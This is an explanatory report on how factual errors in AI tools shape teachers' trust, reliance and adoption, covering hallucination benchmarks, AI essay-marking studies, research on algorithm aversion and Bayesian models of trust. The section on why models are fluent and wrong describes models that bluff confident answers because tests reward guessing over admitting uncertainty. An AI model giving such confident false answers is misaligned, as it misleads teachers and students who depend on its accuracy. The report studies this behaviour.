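# How factual errors in AI tools affect teachers' trust, perceived usefulness and adoption

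## What teachers use AI for and what it means to trust a tool

Generative AI tools produce text, images or grades from a prompt. Some are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others are products for schools. Teachers use them to write lesson plans, explanations, quizzes and feedback, and some teachers let them suggest grades. The output sometimes contains factual errors, such as a wrong date, a wrong solution or an invented source. Teachers may miss these errors and pass them on to a class. If they notice one, they may trust the tool less and stop using it.

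Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot for a lesson plan on the Industrial Revolution. The plan is good, with a sensible sequence, an exercise with historical sources and a closing quiz, and it would have taken her an hour to write. But the timeline says the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1835, and she knows it opened in 1825. She can correct the date in seconds and then check whether the quiz repeats it. It is harder to decide what to do about the rest of the timeline, because she caught this error only because she happens to know about railways, and she does not know all the other dates by heart. She can check them all, which takes up some of the hour she saved, or assume that the one error was a fluke. She also has to decide whether to plan with the chatbot again next week, keep it for tasks without dates, or stop using it.

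### Uses, and who pays for an error

Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reported that 59% of US school educators used AI tools last year. Teachers mostly use AI for preparation. In England, where the polling firm Teacher Tapp questions teachers daily through an app, Wespieser, in *From novelty to normal*, found that 54% of teachers who had used AI for schoolwork used it for lesson planning and 50% for quizzes, but only 11% for live lessons. The University of Illinois' *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI?* also lists topic summaries, student feedback and messages to parents. Wespieser found that 46% of the AI users had used it for marking, though she describes that use as limited in depth. In the one US district that American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) describes, educators used AI less for grading and feedback than for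 planning.

An error affects different people depending on the task. The breakdown below of who is affected is based on reasoning about how each task works, and the example errors are invented.

| Use | Example of a factual error | Who bears the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lesson planning | A wrong date in a timeline | The teacher, in checking time; the class, if the date survives |
| Explanations | Summer comes because the Earth is nearer the Sun | Students, who learn it; later teachers, who have to undo it |
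| Quizzes and tests | An answer key with the wrong option marked as correct | Students who answered correctly; the teacher, who has to re-mark |
| Feedback | A comment that calls a correct step in a proof wrong | The student, who may "fix" work that was right |
| Grading | A low mark for a correct answer | The student, whose record carries the mark; the teacher, who has to defend it |

A teacher has at least two chances to catch a mistake in a lesson plan, once before class and once while teaching. A wrong answer key tends to be discovered when several students complain. A wrong grade harms a student who may see only the number and have no reason to doubt it. An article from the news agency UNB includes a recommendation that students should have a way to report inaccurate grades and that the final decision should stay with the teacher.

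Wespieser concludes that teachers avoid AI where the risk feels high. The lower use for grading in the US district is consistent with this, but there could be a simpler explanation, that the tools are less convenient for grading. School rules probably explain little of it. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, surveyed 2,069 US public school teachers in February and March 2026 and found that only 18% had received any formal guidance. On grading and feedback, 58% had received no guidance of any kind. Among those who did have guidance on grading, one in ten said it discouraged the use of AI, the highest share for any task. So individual teachers usually decide for themselves whether to use AI, and they are also responsible for the result.

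### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

The wrong railway date reads exactly like a right one because of how language models, the systems behind these tools, are trained. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Grammar, spelling and the usual shape of a lesson plan recur constantly in that text, so the model reproduces them well. Dates follow no such pattern, since nothing in a railway's name implies the year it opened. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that this stage produces errors on such facts even when the training text contains none. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get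 at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a national capital wrong, because capitals appear often.

Later training reduces these errors, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. In an earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They compare this to a student who bluffs in an exam by writing "September 30" when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". Human preferences add to the problem, because the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged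 ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). This probably removes a cue that teachers are used to, since unreliable facts in a student's essay often come with poor writing.

### Trust, reliance and adoption

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that draws on research with pilots, drivers and plant operators, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person who trusts a machine expects it to help them reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which in turn shapes the intention to rely on it. Workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using the machine can all affect whether the person acts on that intention, so Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. For example, a teacher may trust a chatbot with vocabulary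 quizzes but never use it because the school network blocks it, or distrust it but use it anyway because thirty reports are due on Friday.

A second tradition treats trust as a willingness to act. Its best-known definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) and quoted by Lee and See, is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *What Explains Teachers' Trust of AI in Education across Six Countries?* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to schools. A teacher who adopts a new tool accepts that it may not work as expected and that they will have to sort out the resulting problems, possibly harming their own performance and their relationship with students. Lee and See object to definitions of this type because they make it hard to separate the effect of trust from the effects of workload and other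 factors. The objection is fair for laboratory work on operators, but the risk a teacher takes on is central in the classroom, and the willingness definition includes it.

By that definition, trust is a teacher's willingness to depend on a tool when a mistake would harm the teacher or the students. Giving a class a chatbot's answer key without reading it takes a good deal of trust, whereas asking the chatbot for a staffroom joke takes none. Distrust is a teacher's unwillingness to depend on a tool for anything important because they expect it to fail.

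Reliance is what a teacher does with a particular output, whether that is accepting, editing, checking or rejecting it. It can be partial or complete. Among Wespieser's respondents, 13% had planned their most recent lesson partly with AI and 1% completely. Adoption is continued use of the tool, as distinct from a stated intention to use it. A teacher who opens the chatbot every morning but throws out today's quiz has adopted the tool without relying on that output. Teachers can also rely on an output without adopting the tool, for example by using one worksheet without reading it and never returning to the chatbot.

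Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a tool on a task and how accurate the tool is on that task. A teacher who distrusts an unreliable tool is therefore well calibrated, and more trust is not always better. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a tool gets 95% of vocabulary questions right and 70% of multi-step maths problems, a teacher who feels about equally comfortable with both has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust applies to one function or to the whole tool, and whether it follows changes over time, which matters for software that its makers keep updating. In the railway case, depending on the specificity of their trust, a teacher who finds the wrong date may lose trust in the chatbot's dates, in its history, or in everything it produces.

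Joann Purcell, a maths teacher and instructional coach near Chicago, trusts AI for specific tasks. In Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), she says it is useful for planning professional development activities for colleagues, but not reliable enough to write maths questions.

Lee and See also describe three bases for trust in a machine. Performance is the machine's record, such as whether the last ten quizzes were right. Process is how it works and whether that suits the job. Purpose is what its designers meant it for. They argue that trust with several bases can be quite stable, while trust with only one can be volatile. This suggests that a teacher who trusts a chatbot only because it has been right so far has no other reason to trust it when it is wrong, while one who already understands that it is prone to errors on one-off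 dates can see a wrong date without changing much else about how they view it. This is an extrapolation, because their review contains no studies of teachers using AI and the machines in it mostly did one fixed job.

### Two opposite failures

Poorly calibrated trust leads to two kinds of mistake, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse and illustrate with cases from industry. Misuse is relying on a machine inappropriately. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting a capable machine. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the machines could have brought.

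Research on AI often uses two narrower terms. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The history teacher shows this bias if she leaves 1835 in the timeline because the plan looks professional. Algorithm aversion is avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. She shows this aversion if she goes back to writing every plan from scratch, although her own plans take longer and contain as many mistakes.

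The last condition in that definition is easy to overlook. Purcell told her interviewer that finding mistakes in AI-written maths questions takes so much effort that she might as well write the questions herself. If she is right about the effort, writing them herself is a sound decision and not a sign of aversion. In the same article, Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, says AI cut the time she needs to write multiple-choice questions from more than an hour to five minutes. A tool saves the time needed to write the material by hand, minus the time spent prompting and checking, and the two teachers may simply need different amounts of time for checking. To show aversion in either teacher, a researcher would need to know how accurate the tool was on that task and how good the alternative was.

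Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, discuss both failures in education and argue from earlier research that novices tend to rely on AI too much and experts too little. They write mainly about learners. If the pattern held for teachers too, the same teacher could do both, because most teachers are experts in some of what they teach and closer to novices in the rest. The history teacher might trust the chatbot too little on railways and too much on the chemistry of steelmaking.

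### From error to adoption

Several steps lead from a false statement in a lesson plan to a teacher's decision to keep or drop the tool, and the sequence can stop at any of them.

1. **Error.** The tool produces a false statement. On many tasks it will not, and then there is nothing to notice. A teacher can still lose trust without an error, by mistaking a correct answer for a wrong one.
2. **Noticing.** The teacher spots the mistake, which makes it a visible error. An error that nobody notices does no damage to trust, however much it does to the students.
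3. **Trust.** The teacher becomes less willing to depend on the tool. This may not happen if she expected occasional mistakes, or it may happen for dates and nothing else.
4. **Perceived usefulness.** The teacher comes to believe less strongly that the tool would improve her work, a belief at the centre of the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard theory of why people take up new software. A teacher can trust a tool less and still find it useful, if checking is quick.
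5. **Use.** The teacher relies on the tool less, or abandons it. Deadlines, habit or a school's subscription may keep her using a tool she thinks poorly of.

A finding about one step therefore doesn't establish what happens at the next. A drop in trust on a questionnaire is weak evidence that teachers will stop using a tool, and steady use is weak evidence that they trust it. Direct evidence is also scarcest for the third step. Few researchers have shown working teachers a single factual error and measured how their trust changed, so much of the evidence on this step comes from studies of other people.

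The steps also feed back on one another. In Lee and See's model, trust affects which information a person takes in and how they interpret it. A teacher who trusts a chatbot will probably check less of what it writes and find fewer of its errors, so her trust can stay high largely regardless of its accuracy. A teacher who has given up on the tool no longer sees the outputs that might restore her trust.

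## Which errors AI tools make and which ones teachers notice

How often teachers see false statements from an AI tool depends on the task and on the model behind the tool. The strongest models of late 2026 probably make very few mistakes in school mathematics, but some of them still invent answers to obscure factual questions. AI marks for essays often differ widely from a human marker's. Researchers know much less about how many of these errors teachers notice.

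### Factual statements

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests factual recall with 3,000 open-answer questions on subjects including the humanities, science, health and law. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model at the start of November on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, answering 68% of the questions correctly.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. Of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or a refusal. It does not measure how often the model is wrong across all questions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis reported much higher rates for leading models at the time, with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 86% for OpenAI's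 GPT-5.5.

The 86% rate for GPT-5.5 covers only the questions it did not get right. It got 57 of every 100 questions right. Of the other 43, it answered about 37 wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to about 6, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Argon gives at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy.

Even the converted figures overstate how many errors a teacher will see in a typical lesson plan. The firm removed questions that had become too easy for the models. The test also covers only what a model has stored, while many chatbots can search the web. Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts implies that a plan on photosynthesis should contain far fewer errors than one on the history of the local canal. Models have also improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) came out in November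 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

### Lesson materials and worked solutions

Published error rates for whole lesson plans and worksheets are scarce, perhaps partly because a plan has no single right answer to score against, so researchers tend to judge whether the material suits the class. For example, *ChatGPT as a tool for posing of mathematical problems by prospective teachers* (Burgos and Tizón-Escamilla, 2026) found that most of the problems trainee teachers produced with ChatGPT were unsuitable for developing algebraic reasoning, which can be true of a problem that contains no factual errors.

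The error rate in worked solutions has fallen sharply. Education Week (2024) recalled a *Wall Street Journal* report that Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, regularly struggled with basic computation. Khan Academy has since changed the tool, including by sending numerical problems to a calculator. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, earned full marks on only 57% of 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

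A model that can do research mathematics should rarely fail on quadratic equations, but a school's product may run on an older or cheaper model. A score based on final answers also gives little information about the steps. A solution can reach the right number by a method the class hasn't learned, or leave a gap in the reasoning that the teacher would have to fill.

### Grading

The best recent measurements concern grading, although most come from universities. Yeadon and colleagues had five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) mark those 1,151 physics answers. Without an answer key, the models were off by roughly 9% to 19% of the available marks, depending on the model. With the key, the error fell to between 7% and 11%. Individual human markers differed from the human majority by about 5%. The models might well do worse with real students' answers,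 since the ones they marked were written by another AI.

The researchers also gave the models an answer key with a mistake in it, such as a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. Their grading error rose to between 22% and 38%, and many correct answers got almost no marks because they did not match the key.

Essays are harder for AI tools to mark. For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led team compared AI marks with the official marks of 761 psychology essays, which 125 students at three UK universities had volunteered. The team tried 27 prompts on each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, from a bare instruction to a full rubric with the expected spread of marks. It used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then combined the three models' marks. The combined mark fell in the same degree band as the human mark (a First, an Upper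 Second and so on) for 63% of the essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan, or about 44% overall when weighted by the number of essays. The average gap between the AI and human marks was 5.2 marks out of 100 at Cambridge and Nottingham and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan. Most UK degree bands are ten marks wide, so a gap of five is often enough to change the band.

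In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, a study from Cardiff and Melbourne, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark each of 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words on seven criteria. In two of the four conditions, the models had only the essays and the rubric. In the other two, they also saw examples of human marks, with or without the marker's feedback.

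The models' average marks looked reasonable, ranging from 3.6 marks below the human mean of 66.1 to 7.3 above it. But on individual essays, their overall marks were up to 24 below the human mark or 21 above it, and on one criterion, organisation, the gap reached 40. The models also gave middling marks to almost everything. Based on the researchers' analysis, an essay that the human marked at 50 would get about 66 from the AI, and one marked at 80 would get about 67. The OpRaise team found a milder version of the same pattern. They also found that the models gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary, features that barely affected the human marks.

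But some of this flattening may come from the human marks. Kay and colleagues had only one human mark per essay. If that marker was generous to an essay, a second marker would tend to give it a lower mark, so even a perfectly fair AI would seem to pull high marks down. When Yeadon and colleagues had five experienced markers grade the same 60 scripts of short physics essays, the correlation between two markers' rankings averaged just 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The AI rankings did not match the human ones either, but the markers agreed so little that there was hardly a shared human ranking to match. This objection is weaker for the OpRaise study, where the official marks had been moderated, but it still applies.

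A zero for a correct physics answer is a factual error, but a 62 where the teacher would have given 66 may just be a difference of opinion. All the models in these three studies now have successors, which may do better.

### What makes an error visible

The history teacher caught the wrong railway date because she already knew the right one. Subject knowledge is the quickest check because she can apply it as she reads. Where she lacks it, she needs something to compare the output with.

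A textbook answer key helps teachers catch a chatbot's errors, because comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem. But if a chatbot writes both a quiz and its key, the key may be wrong too. The false-key results suggest that if a teacher marks with that key, one wrong line could take marks from every student who answered that question correctly. Those results concern models, not teachers, but a tired teacher might make the same mistake.

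Asking a chatbot again is of limited help in checking its marks. When the OpRaise team had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave the identical mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The three models also agreed more with one another than with the human markers, so a teacher who asks a second chatbot may see the same bias twice and take it for confirmation. Repeating a question is more useful for checking obscure facts, because a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday.

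Longer AI output takes more effort to check. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, estimates that a lecturer handles 85,000 words for a single assignment if she reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words on each. To check an AI's marks properly, she would still have to read the 75,000 words of essays, which is most of the work she wanted to avoid, plus the AI's comments. In the OpRaise sample, the AI comments were three to eight times as long as the human ones.

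Teachers can recognise a fluently written false statement only from its content, because the writing style offers few clues. Staff and students in OpRaise's focus groups struggled to tell AI feedback from human feedback when both were the same length.

Students can also point out errors, but they are likely to report fewer of those in their favour, so these errors are likely to stay hidden longer. *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, by Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, reports on 60 US eighth-graders who wrote essays about roller coasters and got automated feedback on which of six physics ideas their essays contained. The software, an older language tool and not generative AI, was wrong about a quarter of the time. In 24 cases it missed an idea that was there, and the students revised that part of the essay in 22 of them. In 67 cases it credited an idea that was absent, and the students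 added or changed the idea in only 15. Students who revise don't necessarily report the error, and many of the 22 revisions may simply have followed the wrong feedback. Still, a student who is told that an idea is present has little reason to check, and less reason to tell the teacher.

### How well teachers spot errors

Most of the direct evidence comes from trainee teachers, and most of it concerns mathematics. In *Exploring the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Math Education*, Kim, Park and Joung (2025) asked trainees to check problems that ChatGPT had written. The trainees were very good at confirming that a problem was sound, but struggled to find and correct errors in the flawed ones. Burgos and Tizón-Escamilla saw similar difficulties among 72 trainees who worked in teams to have ChatGPT write a problem for 11- and 12-year-olds.

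Kim and colleagues' result is consistent with people approving nearly everything. A trainee who accepts every problem scores perfectly on the sound ones and zero on the faulty ones. Some trainees do seem to treat AI output this way. According to Sawyer and Aga, trainee primary teachers in a 2024 study accepted AI-generated maths tasks as perfect and changed little or nothing in them, and one compared the chatbot to a calculator.

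In *Towards Understanding the Error Analysis Thinking*, 39 second-year trainee maths teachers judged correct and incorrect solutions to combinatorics problems, which involve counting possible arrangements. They accurately identified the error in 44% of cases where the solution was incorrect, but they also judged 57% of the correct solutions to be wrong. These trainees were not too accepting, and the topic may explain why, since how plausible a combinatorics answer sounds is a notoriously poor guide to whether it is correct. The figures may not carry over to AI output, because trainees might read a solution with more or less suspicion if they knew a chatbot had written it.

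Such false alarms can also harm the class, because a teacher who wrongly thinks she has found a mistake may add an error to the worksheet when she "corrects" it.

*A Mixed User-Centered Approach to Enable Augmented Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) describes MathAIde, an app that marks photographs of pupils' written maths. Teachers who used it in class changed its verdict to "right" on 130 answers, 16.5% of all those it had captured. In another nine cases they changed the type of error recorded. These figures cover only the mistakes that teachers noticed and corrected. Nobody knows how many they missed, so the figures don't give a detection rate, and the app's real error rate could be considerably higher. The teachers had a good chance of noticing mistakes because they had set the exercises and could compare each verdict with the pupil's own page.

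### How soon a regular user meets a visible error

Even a small error rate adds up over months of use. Suppose that a share *p* of the tool's statements is wrong and that the teacher notices a share *d* of the wrong ones. The chance that any one statement is both wrong and noticed is *p* times *d*, so the chance of getting through it without a noticed error is 1 − *p·d*. If errors are independent of one another, the chance of getting through *n* statements is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, which gives:

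P(at least one noticed error) = 1 − (1 − *p·d*)^*n*

If 1% of statements are wrong and a teacher notices half of the errors, *p·d* is 0.005, and the chance of noticing at least one error is about 39% after 100 statements and about 99% after 1,000. If a lesson plan and its quiz contain 40 checkable statements, a teacher reaches 1,000 after 25 plans, which takes less than a school year at one plan a week. Both the 1% and the 50% are assumptions. The 50% is close to the 44% for trainees on combinatorics, and the 1% is a round number for ordinary school content. The table shows results for other values.

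| Statements wrong (*p*) | Errors noticed (*d*) | Chance after 100 statements | Chance after 1,000 statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 39% |

A tool that is ten times as accurate takes longer to make its first visible error, but the chance of one still reaches 99% after 10,000 statements (last row). The first visible error comes much sooner in an app like MathAIde, where teachers corrected about one verdict in six. At that rate, the chance of at least one correction is 84% after ten answers.

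The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it somewhat overstates the chance that a teacher will notice one. Errors tend to cluster, because a chatbot that puts the wrong date in a timeline will often repeat it in the quiz. If statements came in blocks of ten that were either all right or all wrong, and the teacher either knew the topic of a block or did not, 1,000 statements would amount to only 100 independent chances, and the probability of noticing at least one error would fall from 99% to 39%. Models are also most often wrong about rare facts, which teachers are least likely to know. Multiplying an average error rate by an average detection rate therefore overstates how many errors teachers notice. Even with both corrections, someone who uses the tool regularly for years will almost certainly notice an error, though it is unclear how soon.

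If 1% of the chatbot's statements are wrong (*p*) and the history teacher notices 50% of errors (*d*), she can expect to notice five errors in 1,000 statements and miss five. Which errors she notices depends on what she knows. Suppose that she reads 500 statements on railways, where she notices 90% of errors, and 500 on the chemistry of steelmaking, where she notices 10%. If the chatbot makes 5 errors about railways and 15 about chemistry, she will notice on average 4.5 about railways and 1.5 about chemistry. The errors she notices suggest that the chatbot is three times worse at history than at chemistry, although it is actually three times worse at chemistry. A chemistry teacher with the opposite strengths, reading the same statements, would notice on average 13.5 errors about chemistry and 0.5 about railways, so the two teachers could reasonably disagree about how good the chatbot is.

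## How one observed error changes trust

When the history teacher finds the wrong railway date, her trust in the chatbot might dip slightly or collapse. Most of the relevant studies used university students or paid online participants, not teachers. Participants usually saw a series of errors rather than one, and many of the tools were simple statistical ones, so applying the results to a teacher with a chatbot is an extrapolation.

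### After people see an algorithm err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in the United States. The students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. But students who were told why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

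What people say about a machine can also differ from how they use it. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (2002), by some of the same researchers, reports on nearly 275 students who did a similar detection task. The students favoured automated aids over human ones in questionnaires, but during the task they were more likely to neglect useful help from an automated aid than from a person, and they tended to rely on themselves over both.

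The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They predicted how well real past applicants had done, as a percentile among their classmates, from eight facts about each one, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions beside the true results. Another group made 15 predictions and then saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten further predictions would depend on the model's accuracy or their own.

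The algorithm was more accurate than the participants in all five studies. In the admissions task, people's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the algorithm's. In a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, their error was 90% to 97% larger. Still, people who had seen the algorithm's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the studies, 741 people saw both the human and the algorithm results. Although 83% of them saw the algorithm do better, this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

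Seeing the algorithm's results also lowered people's confidence in it. In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the algorithm at 3.04 out of 5 on average, while those who had seen only the algorithm's results rated it at 2.49. Confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fifth study, people chose between the algorithm's predictions and a stranger's, and seeing the algorithm's results still made them less likely to choose it, so wounded pride can't fully explain the effect.

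The effect was not always large. In the biggest study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the algorithm was more likely than they were to rank a state exactly right. In this group, 63% of those who had not seen the algorithm perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

The history teacher's situation also differs from these participants' in two ways. She has seen one false date in an otherwise good plan. The participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, and in the admissions task the algorithm missed the true percentile by about 23 points on average, so nearly every forecast was visibly off. They also had to choose one source in advance for all their bonus predictions, while she can correct the date and keep the plan.

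Participants in the later studies rated the algorithm as worse than people at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That belief may partly explain the harsher treatment, since a mistake matters more if the algorithm will repeat it. A teacher might think the same about a chatbot, because correcting a date in one conversation may not prevent the same error in the next.

Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, attribute much of people's aversion to algorithms to blatant mistakes, which they define as errors that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. In four experiments, people relied less on algorithms after seeing such mistakes. Mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot reduced reliance less, both with a statistical model in an estimation task and with a large language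 model in a reasoning task. One experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion, and blatant mistakes seemed to contribute to the aversion there too.

The same researchers found that people avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. This supports the finding that visible errors put people off, but it counts against the idea that people are much stricter with machines than with each other. Dating a railway to 1285 instead of 1825 would be blatant in this sense, but dating it to 1835 would not, because most people wouldn't notice it. The 1835 date may look just as obviously wrong to a history teacher, though. In the first experiment, the effect shrank when Müller-Trede and colleagues increased participants' expertise, so teachers who know a subject well might react less strongly than a layperson who spots the same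 error.

### Trust before the first error

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem at first to contradict all this. They found that people often give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from other people. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could then revise their guess. Half believed the advice came from an algorithm and half believed it came from other participants. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, so someone who changed their guess from 143 to 153 had moved 50% of the way. On average, people moved 45% of the way when they believed the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they believed it came from other participants.

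The results were similar for forecasts of a song's place in the charts (37% against 21%) and of whether one stranger would like another (38% against 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the experiment about strangers, the researchers on average expected people to prefer the human advice.

Whether participants had seen the algorithm err can explain the difference between the two sets of findings. In these experiments they had not, because they received no information about its past performance. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst's team, but only the version in which people see no results beforehand. Given the choice, 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. The original participants had also either preferred the algorithm or been indifferent before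 they saw it perform. So people seem fairly willing to rely on an algorithm at first, but less willing after they see its mistakes.

There is at least one exception. In a 1999 study by Dijkstra, cited by Logg and colleagues, people agreed more with arguments from a computerised "expert system" than with the same arguments from a person, and continued to do so after seeing the system err.

Expertise also affects how much people trust advice before they see an error. In the last of the main experiments, 70 US national security professionals and 301 laypeople forecast world events and business outcomes, and also estimated a person's weight. The professionals relied little on advice from any source, and when the algorithm's advice was available, they forecast less accurately than the laypeople. If teachers resemble them, a history teacher may discount a chatbot's answers about history before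 it makes any mistakes. Her low trust would then reflect a general reluctance to take advice, but a researcher who measured only that trust might mistake it for a reaction to errors.

### Two calculations of the drop

How far a teacher's trust should fall after one error depends on what she believed about the tool beforehand. Two simple calculations with invented numbers show how much those beliefs matter. They cover only her estimate of the tool's accuracy, which is one part of trust.

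Suppose two teachers both expect a chatbot to get 95% of its statements right. One has used it for months and checked a lot of its output. The other started yesterday and is relying on what a colleague told her. The Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a standard way to describe such beliefs. Here *a* works like a count of correct statements seen and *b* like a count of errors. The expected accuracy is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each new statement adds 1 to *a* if it is correct or to *b* if it is wrong. The experienced teacher's belief is Beta(95, 5), as if she had checked 100 statements. The new user's belief is Beta(1.9, 0.1), as if she had checked two.

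| | Experienced user, Beta(95, 5) | New user, Beta(1.9, 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected accuracy before the error | 95% | 95% |
| After one error | 95/101, about 94% | 1.9/3, about 63% |
| After 19 more statements, all correct | 114/120 = 95% | 20.9/22 = 95% |

The same error lowers the experienced user's estimate of the tool's accuracy by one percentage point and the new user's by 32. Both reactions are reasonable, since the new user had almost no evidence for her initial estimate of 95%. Each of them then needs 19 correct statements to return to their original estimate. The error would have affected the new user much less if it had come later. If her first 20 statements had been correct, her estimate would have risen to 99.5%, and the error would then have lowered it to about 95%.

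The second calculation treats an error as a clue to what kind of tool this is. Suppose there are two kinds, one that gets 1% of statements wrong and one, perhaps a school product on an older model, that gets 20% wrong. The teacher is 90% sure that she has the better kind. The better kind rarely errs, so a single error points strongly towards the other. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has the better kind falls to:

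(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20) = 0.009 / 0.029 ≈ 31%

The accuracy she expects from the next statement falls from about 97% to 86%. A second error would lower it to about 80%, close to the worse tool's actual accuracy, and a third would barely change it. In this example, the first error lowers her expectation about twice as much as the second.

Her trust recovers slowly because both kinds of tool are usually correct. Each correct statement multiplies the odds that she has the better kind by only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. The error divided those odds by 20, so she needs 15 correct statements in a row to be at least 90% sure again.

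That assumes she checks each statement and would catch any error. If she catches only half of the errors, a statement that looks correct is weaker evidence that the tool is good. Noticing an error still lowers her confidence from 90% to 31%, but she needs 30 apparently correct statements to return to 90%. If she stops using the chatbot after the first error, she sees no further statements and stays at 31%.

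The calculation also suggests why an explanation softened the reaction in the Fort Sill experiments. Suppose the teacher learns that even good chatbots often get obscure dates wrong, and that the better kind fails on 10% of them and the worse kind on 20%. A wrong date is then only weak evidence of which kind she has, and the probability that she has the better kind falls only from 90% to 82%. The danger is that an explanation can have this effect whether or not it is true, as it probably did for the students who went on to trust unreliable aids.

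### Errors made by generative AI

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on errors by generative AI. Each of the 577 US adults in the study saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

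The researchers then measured reliance by asking participants, for each new diagram, the most they would pay for a chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Under these rules people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so a bid is a fairly accurate measure of how well they expect to do.

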